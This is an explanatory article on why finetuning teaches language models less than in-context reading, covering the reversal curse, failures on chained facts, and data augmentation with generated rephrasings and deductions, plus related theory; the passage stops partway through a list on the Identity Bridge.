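# Finetuning language models on inferences they drew in context

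## Why finetuning on a text teaches less than reading it in context

Finetuning on in-context inferences is a technique for adding new knowledge to a language model. A developer puts documents into the model's prompt and has the model write out rephrasings and consequences of what they state. The developer then trains a model on this output along with the documents, so that it can answer questions about them later without having them in its prompt. Language models can usually draw simple conclusions from a text in their prompt, but they often fail to draw the same conclusions after training on that text. The technique is meant to address this weakness, which researchers have studied closely since 2023.

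### Weights and prompts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's running example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and other words less. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The German word "Trägheit", for example, is three tokens.

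A neural network computes the probabilities, and what it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion such numbers. Pretraining sets them. A training program runs through trillions of tokens of text, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and shifts the weights a little so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

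L = − log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the model assigns to w₂ after w₁. Each token is a target once, and the model predicts it using only the tokens to its left.

Finetuning trains an already trained model further on a chosen dataset, which also changes its weights. Companies use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with good responses. They can also finetune a model on manuals, reports or news, hoping to store their contents in the weights.

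The alternative is to put the text into the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting doesn't change the network's weights. It changes only the context and therefore the activations, the temporary values the network computes as it processes the input. They still count this as learning, known as in-context learning, because the right prompt can improve the model's performance. It lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

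A closed-book question, asked without the source text, tests whether a fact has reached the model's weights. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* with no other text in the prompt, the model has to produce "Charles" and then "Darwin" from its weights. If the prompt included a biography of Darwin, the same question would test only whether the model can find the answer there.

### The reversal curse

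*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of the weakness. It used facts about fictional celebrities, which GPT-4 invented so that no model could have met them in pretraining. For example, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30, every sentence put the description first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate sentences, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be stated either way. The test left these people out. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

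Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these documents, then tested them with questions and sentence openings that did not occur in training. Some prompts kept the order of the training text. Others reversed it, so a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" had to name the director. In a separate test, they gave GPT-3 the original sentence and the reversed question together in the prompt. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

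| Order in the training sentences | Same order at test | Reverse order at test | Reverse order, sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50.0% understates what the model learned, since a long description is much harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros do reflect a failure to learn the reversed fact. Berglund and colleagues compared the probability that the finetuned models gave the correct name with that of a random name, and found no significant difference across twelve finetuning runs. Using a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help, and neither did switching to Llama-7b, which is from a different model family. When they finetuned on instructions such as "Answer with X when you see Y" and then asked Y, accuracy stayed below 7%. It was above 80% when the instructions gave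 the question before the answer.

The comparison slightly favored prompting, because each prompt held a single relevant sentence right next to the question, along with three worked examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) later removed that advantage in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by putting the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model still picked the right name nearly every time, but it almost never did so after finetuning.

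Real facts give weaker evidence of the same effect. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of parent and child appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold personal information. Llama-1 base models, which were not trained to withhold it, showed a similar gap.

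The problem persists in newer models. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen found in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) that finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on an enlarged version of the celebrity dataset, even with sixteen attempts at each question.

The loss formula may explain this. When a sentence begins with "Daphne Barrington" and ends with her film, the loss includes terms for predicting the description from the name but none for predicting the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may therefore change the network's representation of the name to include the description, without needing to change its representation of the description to include the name.

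Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this account by changing what the model has to predict. They put a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, so that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had to restore the missing words. When the blanked-out words sometimes included the name, the model had to produce it from the description, and accuracy on reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to 45.0%. When the name was never blanked out, accuracy was 0%. So the model needs practice at producing the name from the description, which ordinary training on a forward sentence doesn't provide. Models that predict from left to right can still partly overcome the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached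 50% on reversal tasks with a one-billion-parameter model and specially designed training data. Training on forward facts alone gave almost no success.

### Deductions and wordings that finetuning misses

Reversing a statement takes one fact, but many useful conclusions need two, and finetuning falls short on these too. Suppose a model trains on documents that include two facts, that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. It follows that gruds are rony, but the documents never state this. The words come from a dataset by Lampinen and colleagues and stand for dogs, mammals and warm-blooded. They are nonsense so that the model can't rely on what it learned about dogs in pretraining. Gemini 1.5 Flash got clearly more of these deductions right with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning on them.

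Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that models finetuned on individual facts could recall them but usually failed to combine them. They took real but obscure facts from a biomedical and an academic database, of which the models got at most about 6% right beforehand, and finetuned six Qwen and Llama models on them as single questions and answers. For example, they trained the models on one question about which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and another about which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin), then tested them with a chained question about which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. The finetuned models recalled 97% to 100% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 5% to 18% of the chained questions.

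Accuracy was higher, from 77% to 98%, when the model had to find one gene that carries both of two given drugs, but the model has often already memorised that gene for each drug separately. The chained questions are therefore a better test of whether a model can use what it has stored.

Dai and colleagues also looked for the missing knowledge inside the model by copying its internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another while it answered. With the most effective pair of layers, chained accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. They picked that pair by looking at the results, so these figures are an upper bound on what such copying can do. Because copying adds no outside information, a good part of what the model needed was already in its weights, but the computation for a two-step question did not reach it.

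A finetuned model can fail to recall a fact when the prompt is worded differently from the training text. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) finetuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model was right 99.5% of the time when asked to continue "The capital of X is", but never when asked to continue the list entry "- Capital of X:", even after four times as much training. Another copy of the model was first trained on the capitals of other invented countries in five wordings, none of them the list entry. After the same finetuning on the new countries, still using only "The capital of X is Y" statements, it completed the list entry correctly 97.7% of the time.

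The two copies had learned the new capitals equally well but differed in their practice at retrieving a fact through a request of that kind. The practice carried over even when Jang and colleagues used wrong capitals for it (63.9%) or currencies in place of capitals (90.0%). It helped less when the test wording was unlike the practice set. One of the five practised wordings was "Capital of A: B", which is the list entry without its dash. For "X's capital is", which shared no pair of adjacent tokens with anything in the practice set, accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. Variety in the training text helps most when some of it resembles the question a user will later ask.

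### Earlier comparisons

Earlier comparisons of finetuning with in-context learning disagreed. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reported that in-context learning with carefully chosen examples beat finetuning on three tasks. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion.

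Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, suspected that in-context learning had looked better than finetuning partly because the comparisons were unequal. Most studies had compared in-context learning in very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with finetuning in models of a few hundred million. Mosbach and colleagues used OPT models for both methods, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples. The two methods performed comparably. With sixteen examples, a finetuned model of 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as in-context learning with the 30-billion one, even on test sets designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. On those sets, finetuning often did better than in-context learning at equal model size.

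This does not contradict the reversal curse, because Mosbach and colleagues tested a different kind of task. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. In these input-output tasks, the test item contains the information the model needs, and the training examples show only what kind of judgement to make. The model doesn't have to recall a fact from training, such as who Daphne Barrington is. Lampinen and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly used tasks like these, which leaves open how the two methods compare when the training text contains new facts and the model must answer questions without that text in context.

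*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the origins of the difference between the two ways of learning as poorly understood. One possible cause it proposes is that finetuning suppresses features of the input that do not matter for the training task, while in-context learning keeps them. A later question may depend on the suppressed features.

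The training data lacked the sentence that would have taught the model to name the director of "A Journey Through Time", but the model could have written that sentence itself with the original text in its prompt. This raises the question of whether a developer who wants a model to answer closed-book questions about new documents can finetune it on the inferences it draws when those documents are in context.

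## How the augmentation works, step by step

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write the missing sentences in two passes over their training documents, first one sentence at a time and then one document at a time with the whole corpus in the prompt.

### The recipe

The method starts from a corpus D of N documents. A generator writes new text from D, and a target model trains on the result. The same model can do both.

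1. Local pass: for each sentence in D, put that sentence alone in the generator's prompt and ask for rephrasings and other statements that follow from it. Save the output as L.
2. Global pass: for each document d in D, put all of D in the prompt, then d once more, and ask for the consequences of d. Save the output as G.
3. Split D, L and G into training examples, usually one sentence each.
4. Finetune the target model on the examples from all three.
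5. Ask closed-book questions whose answers follow from D, including ones that D never states.

Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash for 200 to 1,000 steps, with 8 or 16 examples per step. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions without showing it the choices. They measured the probability the model gave each candidate answer and counted the question as correct if the right answer had the highest probability. For the dataset of invented animals and objects, they took the wrong candidates from true statements about other things, so a model could not succeed just by picking a familiar phrase.

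### The prompts

In the local prompt, Lampinen and colleagues ask the model for "possible novel statements and rephrasings" that follow from a sentence by itself. They tell it to use only logic and language, whether or not the things in the sentence exist. The prompt contains two worked examples. One begins with "trillips are taller than zax" and gives three inferences: trillips have greater height than zax, zax are shorter than trillips, and zax have lower heights than trillips. The other does the same for the claim that engineering is simpler than science.

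The instructions don't mention reversals, so the model has to pick them up from the worked examples. This means that whoever wrote the prompt already knew reversals would matter. Chaudhry and colleagues object that such augmentation assumes the structure of the task, so a new kind of task needs a new kind of augmentation.

The global prompt introduces the whole corpus as a set of documents, followed by an instruction to rephrase one target document or to reason through the consequences of its statements. It has no worked examples. Lampinen and colleagues ask the model to state every consequence as explicitly as possible, in the format of the source documents. The output therefore looks like more of the corpus, but states conclusions that the corpus only implies.

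A third prompt, written for comparison, gives the model one document and no corpus, so the model can combine sentences within that document but can't connect it to others.

### A worked example

Take a corpus of three short documents in invented words.

- Document 1: Pelds are a type of drane. Pelds are heavier than skeems.
- Document 2: Every drane eats brask. Skeems eat florn.
- Document 3: Brask grows only in the Tolm valley.

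In the local pass, the generator works on the five sentences separately and might write this:

| Original sentence | Rephrasing | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Pelds are a type of drane. | Every peld is a drane. | Dranes include pelds. |
| Pelds are heavier than skeems. | Pelds weigh more than skeems. | Skeems are lighter than pelds. |
| Every drane eats brask. | All dranes feed on brask. | Brask is food for every drane. |
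| Skeems eat florn. | Skeems feed on florn. | Florn is food for skeems. |
| Brask grows only in the Tolm valley. | Brask grows nowhere but the Tolm valley. | The Tolm valley is the only place where brask grows. |

None of these sentences reveals what pelds eat, because no single sentence of the corpus contains both "pelds" and "brask". The global pass can supply the answer. With all three documents in the prompt and document 1 as the target, the generator might write:

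"Pelds belong to the dranes. Pelds eat brask. The brask that pelds eat comes from the Tolm valley. Skeems weigh less than pelds."

The second sentence joins documents 1 and 2, and the third joins all three. With document 2 as the target, the generator might write "Brask is food for pelds, which are dranes. Dranes eat food from the Tolm valley." For document 3, it might write "The Tolm valley supplies food for dranes. The Tolm valley supplies food for pelds." The generator has linked pelds to brask and to the valley in both orders, which avoids the reversal curse.

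With one sentence per example, the finetuning set has 23 examples: 5 originals, 10 from the local pass and 8 from the global pass. The test question is "What do pelds eat?", and the candidates are "brask" and "florn". No original document answers it, and a model could wrongly choose florn because document 1 mentions pelds and skeems together. After augmentation, the training set includes "Pelds eat brask", which the generator inferred, so the target model can answer by recalling that sentence.

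The generator could also have written "Pelds live in the Tolm valley." That sounds natural but doesn't follow, since somebody might carry the brask elsewhere. The recipe has no step that would catch the mistake, so the target model would train on it like any other sentence.

### Splitting documents into sentences

Lampinen and colleagues tried two ways of cutting a document into training examples. In independent splitting, each sentence becomes its own example. The generator's four sentences about document 1 become four examples, one of which is just "Pelds eat brask."

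In cumulative splitting, the first example is the first sentence, the second example is the first two sentences, and so on up to the whole document. The same four sentences again give four examples, but these contain ten sentences in total. A document of 12 sentences grows to 78. If every token counts towards the loss, the model trains on the first sentence twelve times and on the last one once.

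Splitting matters because the loss is low on words the model can copy from earlier in the same training example. Suppose an example states the same fact three times in different words, as augmented documents often do. After the first statement, the model can predict the key word in the others by copying it. If it gives "brask" a probability of 0.98, the loss on that word is about 0.02. Without the earlier statement, it might give "brask" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6, and training would change the weights much more. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why independent splitting helped with augmented data. Splitting sometimes hurt when they trained on the original documents alone.

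Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) give stronger evidence for the explanation in *New News*. They trained models on questions and answers about invented news items and found that putting the news item before the question in the same training example removed nearly all the benefit. They call this contextual shadowing.

Independent splitting removes context that some sentences need. A model learns nothing from "They eat it every winter" without the earlier sentences that explain "they" and "it". Cumulative splitting keeps those sentences, but it also keeps text that the model can copy from. A generator can make each sentence clear on its own by naming things in full each time, as in the worked example.

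### What the global pass costs

In the global pass, the generator reads the entire corpus again for every document. If the corpus has T tokens, it reads about N × T tokens in total. Lampinen and colleagues' largest invented-word dataset has 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences. Assume an average of 12 sentences per document and 15 tokens per sentence, which makes 180 tokens per document. Then:

T = 2,200 × 180 = 396,000 tokens

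N × T = 2,200 × 396,000 ≈ 871 million tokens

The local pass uses far fewer tokens, roughly 4 million in total. It needs 26,400 prompts, one per sentence, each with about 150 tokens of instructions and examples.

T grows with the number of documents, so the amount of text read in the global pass grows with the square of that number. Chaudhry and colleagues reused the recipe on 7,140 documents, which would mean about ten times as much reading if their documents were equally long. They list poor scaling as a drawback of augmentation, since every piece of training data needs its own generated text. The corpus also has to fit in the prompt. A generator with a limit of one million tokens could take the 396,000-token corpus but not one three times as large.

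Caching avoids much of the computation. A language model's computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Lampinen and colleagues put the corpus first and the target document last, so all 2,200 prompts are identical until the target document begins. The generator can process the shared part once, store the results and reuse them for every prompt. With each document processed once more as a target, the total is about 2T, or 792,000 tokens, which is 1,100 times fewer than the 871 million needed without caching. If the target document came first, the generator could reuse almost none of the results.

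The saving in money is smaller, because the generator still has to access the stored results for each token it reads or writes. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for stored tokens, the global pass would cost as much as reading about 88 million tokens at the normal price.

The global pass could also use fewer documents. When Lampinen and colleagues tested in-context learning on their largest datasets, they put a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the model did worse with very long prompts. Doing the same here would reduce the input to about 109 million tokens, but the generator would miss any connection to a document that the sample left out.

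### What the generator writes

Other researchers have used the same plan with different kinds of generated text, the simplest being paraphrases. Park and colleagues had a model paraphrase a news item ten times in one conversation, each time asking for a different style and wording. Because the earlier versions stay in the prompt, the model can avoid repeating them.

They also asked for implications, but they prompted for a paragraph on what the news might lead to. This invites speculation, so the results were very different from Lampinen and colleagues' logical consequences. For a news item about a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat, a small model wrote that the discovery could create jobs in the poultry industry and that the virus might disturb the microbes in soil and water. A target model that trains on these guesses learns them along with the news. Deductive closure training, an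 earlier method, is closer to Lampinen and colleagues' approach because it has a model write out deductions from the training documents.

Park and colleagues generated questions and answers with a procedure called Self-QA, which uses two conversations. In the first, the model has the news in its prompt and writes ten questions to test whether someone knows it. In the second, it answers each question with the news again in its prompt, under instructions to reason step by step and to act as if it already knew the news. The last instruction is meant to prevent answers that begin "According to the article", which would teach the target model to rely on a text it won't have when it answers.

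*MeMo* (Quek, Lee et al., 2026) also uses a generator to write questions and answers, but in several steps. The generator first writes questions about what a piece of text states and implies, then merges related ones into questions that need several facts to answer. Next it checks that each question makes sense without the source, rewrites those that don't, such as "What did they propose?", and discards any that are still unclear. It then writes questions that describe a person or thing and have the name as the answer, which trains the model to recall a name from a description, the direction that the reversal curse blocks. Finally, it writes questions that combine several documents.

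A generator can also write passages about how things in a document relate to each other. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that first has a model list the people, places and concepts in a document. The model then writes a passage about each pair and each group of three, with the document in its prompt. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short document can yield a lot of training data. The passages also vary because each prompt covers a different combination.

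Researchers can fix the kinds of text to generate in advance or let the model choose them. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts and generates the same amount of text with each. The prompts ask for implications, questions, explanations of key concepts, a mind map, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, and then applies each of them. For a text about a historical period, it might put the events on a timeline. A second version tells the model what kind of test to expect, such as a trivia competition, and has it imagine the questions before it chooses how to study.

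### How much the generator has in its prompt

Most of these methods, including EntiGraph and those of Park and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, give the generator one document at a time. The generator processes each document once per prompt, so the compute required grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. But it can't draw a conclusion that depends on facts from two documents unless it learned one of those facts in training.

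*WRAP++* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from pairs of pages in the English Wikipedia, which has about 8.4 billion tokens and is far too large for any prompt. It pairs two pages if each links to the other, or if one links to the other and both link to the same third page. The generator must write questions that need both pages, along with the chain of facts that leads to the answer, and it may not use labels such as "Passage A". Zhou and colleagues found that random pairs work less well, because the generator invents connections between unrelated pages.

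Quek and colleagues work with groups of documents. In their last step, the generator reads the questions and answers it has already written about each document in the group, instead of the documents themselves. It can then look for connections across many documents at once, but can find only those involving facts it has already extracted.

With global augmentation, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance which documents belong together. This suits a small corpus whose connections are unknown. For a large corpus, the developer needs some way to guess which documents are related, such as links between them.

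### Which model generates

Some researchers have the target model write its own training data, and others use a separate model, which is often stronger.

| Study | Generator | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | the same model |
| Tang and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-7B | the same model |
| Tang and colleagues, long articles and stories | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3 8B |
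| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Llama 3 8B |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMo-3 7B and 32B |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | a more capable Gemini model | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Which model writes the training data affects what an experiment can show. If a model writes its own, any improvement comes from moving what it can already do with a prompt into its weights. If GPT-4-turbo writes data for a model with 8 billion parameters, some of the improvement may come from GPT-4-turbo's better reasoning, or from facts missing from the documents. Tang and colleagues try to limit the second effect. Six of their seven prompts for models without instruction training forbid general background knowledge and facts that the text doesn't mention. The seventh, which is for generating implications, has no such rule.

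Park and colleagues separated the roles of generator and target model by training each of their six models on data from every other one. They found that learning the news required both a good enough generator and a good enough target model, and that a strong model could learn from a weaker model's data and outperform the weaker model.

A developer can also train the generator to write text that the target model learns from easily. SEAL, a method that Tang and colleagues compare with their own, does this over many rounds. In each round, the generator writes training data, the target model finetunes on it, and the generator gets a reward that depends on how well the target model then answers questions about the documents. This requires test questions, which a developer may not have for new documents.

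## Theoretical arguments about what extra inference can add

The generator produces its text using only the corpus and its own weights, with no new observations of pelds or film directors, so it is not obvious why training on that text should help.

The mutual information I(X; Y), from Claude Shannon's information theory, is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function t, the data processing inequality holds:

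I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be the corpus, t(X) the corpus plus the inferences generated from it, and Y the answer to a question. Then t(X) contains the same information about Y as X does. A stronger generator may add facts from its own pretraining, but that can't explain gains when a model writes its own training data.

### Usable information

Mutual information assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

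Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader can use. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. V must also let the reader ignore the input. Then:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule in V achieves

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same, when the reader gets no input

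I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line is the usable information, the number of bits by which the input improves the reader's best prediction. This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible prediction rule. With a smaller V, computation can increase the usable information.

For example, a corpus might contain two documents. The first states which of two groups pelds belong to, and the second states what each group eats. The four possible versions of the corpus are equally likely.

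| Document 1 | Document 2 | What pelds eat |
|---|---|---|
| Pelds are dranes. | Dranes eat brask, skolts eat florn. | brask |
| Pelds are dranes. | Dranes eat florn, skolts eat brask. | florn |
| Pelds are skolts. | Dranes eat brask, skolts eat florn. | florn |
| Pelds are skolts. | Dranes eat florn, skolts eat brask. | brask |

Together the documents settle the answer, so the corpus holds 1 bit of Shannon information about it. Suppose every rule in V can use only one document. Whichever document a rule uses, brask and florn remain equally likely. The best prediction is 50% for each, which has an expected log loss of 1 bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is 0. A generator that can use both documents then adds a third, "Pelds eat brask" or "Pelds eat florn". A rule in V can use that document alone, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information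 stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to testing datasets, argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality concerns Shannon information and nobody disputes that it holds there.

Treating a finetuned model as a reader limited to one document oversimplifies it, though the models that Dai and colleagues tested on chained questions came close to that limit. The definition also fits finetuning only loosely, because Xu and colleagues assume the reader has X when making the prediction, whereas a finetuned model sees the corpus only during training. Applying the measure to finetuning would require V to contain rules of the form "finetune on this text, then answer without it", and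 that set is far too complicated to write down. So the theory explains how augmentation can help but can't be used to predict how much it will.

### Learning by thinking

People also learn without new observations. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, reviews studies in which students who explained a text to themselves learned more than others, with the largest gains on problems that went beyond the text. She gives the example of a driver who knows that today is Wednesday and that a campus car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but hasn't realised that it is off limits today. The driver can't act on that conclusion until they put the two facts together.

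Lombrozo argues that thinking can make knowledge more accessible by turning it into a form that can be used in a later task. For example, it is easier to see whether a number is even when it is written in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, although both stand for the same number. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their method in the same way. In their view, the reversals and deductions were always implicit in the corpus, and training on them makes them accessible when someone asks a question.

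Lombrozo also argues that a learner with limited resources should do much of its thinking on demand, because the implications of what it learns are endless, mistakes spread, and it doesn't know which conclusions it will need later. With augmentation, the generator instead draws conclusions before anyone has asked a question. By Lombrozo's argument, augmentation should work best on a narrow subject where a developer can guess the questions. When the questions are unpredictable, the case is stronger for keeping the documents available and reasoning over them when needed.

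### Why training on "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

Shannon's mutual information is symmetric, so a name carries as much information about a description as the description does about the name. Usable information can be asymmetric, as when multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. A language model trained on sentences that put the name first has a similar asymmetry, and a toy model can show where it comes from.

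Suppose a model has six words, the names Ada, Ben and Cleo and the descriptions pilot, baker and judge. Its weights are a table of scores, with one row for each word. The score s(u, v) determines how likely word v is to come after word u:

p(v | u) = exp(s(u, v)) / (sum of exp(s(u, w)) over all six words w)

All 36 scores start at 0, so each word has probability 1/6 after any word. The training sentences are "Ada pilot", "Ben baker" and "Cleo judge". The loss for the first, −log p(pilot | Ada), depends only on the row for Ada. A training step of size 1 raises s(Ada, pilot) by 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 and lowers the other five scores in that row by 1/6. It doesn't change the row for pilot, which contains the score for "Ada" after "pilot".

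| Prediction | Before training | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pilot" after "Ada" | 17% | 35% | 91% |
| "Ada" after "pilot" | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The second line would stay at 17% even after a million steps, because no training sentence has anything after "pilot". If a generator adds the sentence "pilot Ada", the row for "pilot" gets its own loss, and the probability of "Ada" rises just as the probability of "pilot" did. The model misses two-step conclusions for a similar reason. If its vocabulary also included "Oslo" and it trained on "pilot Oslo", the score for "Oslo" after "Ada" would still never go up.

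*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves versions of both results for a one-layer transformer, a minimal form of the network behind most language models. As in Berglund and colleagues' work, the training data included other pairs in both orders. Even so, as training continued, the probability of the trained direction approached 1, while that of the unseen direction never exceeded 1/M, where M is the number of words. The same limit applied to A → C when the model trained on A → B and B → C in separate sequences. Zhu and colleagues note that the model might learn A → C if both steps were in the same sequence. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction, and it did no better than random guessing on the missing directions.

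These proofs represent each person or thing as a single token whose weights are mostly its own. A pretrained language model shares its weights across all its words, so training on one sentence can change its predictions about others. Lampinen and colleagues found that finetuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. They suggest that a fact like "eagles have wings" may give the model another way to get from eagles to birds.

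Zhu and colleagues point out that changing the loss to train both directions at once might also teach a model trained on "John is tall" to write "tall is John".

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Generated rephrasings have a different justification, which comes from earlier experiments. In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had one sentence each on the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

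With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Variety in the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies per person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording in five sentence orders | 70% |
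| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer just before the text named it, but almost never earlier. When the model had seen five versions of each biography, with different wording and shuffled sentences, a classifier could identify the employer nearly every time before the text had mentioned any of the six facts. The first model had apparently learned the employer as whatever follows a particular birth date, city, university and subject. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those cues.

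Training on several differently worded biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people who had only one. A pretrained language model has already read about many people in many wordings, so it should have less trouble with facts that appear in only one wording than these models, which were trained only on this kind of data. There is still reason to include rephrasings, since a new fact seen in a single wording may end up tied to the words around it.

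In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that variety in wording wasn't enough for questions that need even one step of reasoning. Their models had trained on five shuffled biographies of each person and could retrieve single facts almost perfectly. After finetuning on 10,000 people, a model could tell whether a person outside that group was born in an even-numbered month 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 94% when it wrote down the month first. When the task was to compare two people's subjects on an arbitrary ranking, the model did barely better than guessing (54%) even after finetuning on 50,000 people, but it reached 99.6% when it wrote down both subjects first.

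The models were even worse at identifying a person from their details. Given all six facts and asked only for the first name, they scored near zero, however varied the wording. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some facts before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a left-to-right language model can't infer "B equals A" from "A equals B" unless its training data also includes the reversed form.

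### The Identity Bridge

Ma and colleagues found an exception. They added sentences that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and called this the Identity Bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

Their proof is for a one-layer transformer that reads a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband". It rests on several assumptions:

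- The model always gives both words equal attention, so training changes only the weights that turn them into a prediction.
- Each person has an independent vector.
- The vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", and the identity relation has a vector of zero. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised picture of what a model learns in pretraining.
- The optimisation problem that describes the trained weights has a single best solution.

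Many different weights would fit the training data. In this model, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards those with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Keeping this sum small favours matrices with a simple, repetitive pattern. An example with one couple and no relation words shows the effect. The rows of a two-by-two matrix stand for the input, Alice or Bob, and the columns for the output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a weight of 1 from Alice to Bob. The weight from Bob to Alice is x.

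| Training data | Matrix (rows: from Alice, from Bob) | Nuclear norm for x from 0 to 1 | Smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | (0, 1), (x, 0) | 1 + x | x = 0 |
| Forward fact and identity sentences | (1, 1), (x, 1) | √((1 − x)² + 4) | x = 1 |

When a model is trained only on the forward fact, any link from Bob back to Alice increases the norm, so the model doesn't learn one. The identity sentences require weights of 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. With those weights, adding the link from Bob to Alice reduces the norm from about 2.24 to 2. Ma and colleagues prove that, for two or more couples, a model trained only on forward facts gives all the wives the same score when asked for Bob's wife. Adding the identity sentences makes the right wife score higher than everyone else.

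The experiments with a real language model were less clean. Ma and colleagues randomly paired real first names into 100 couples and finetuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model never learned the reversals, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. What worked was a more elaborate set of questions and answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
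- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

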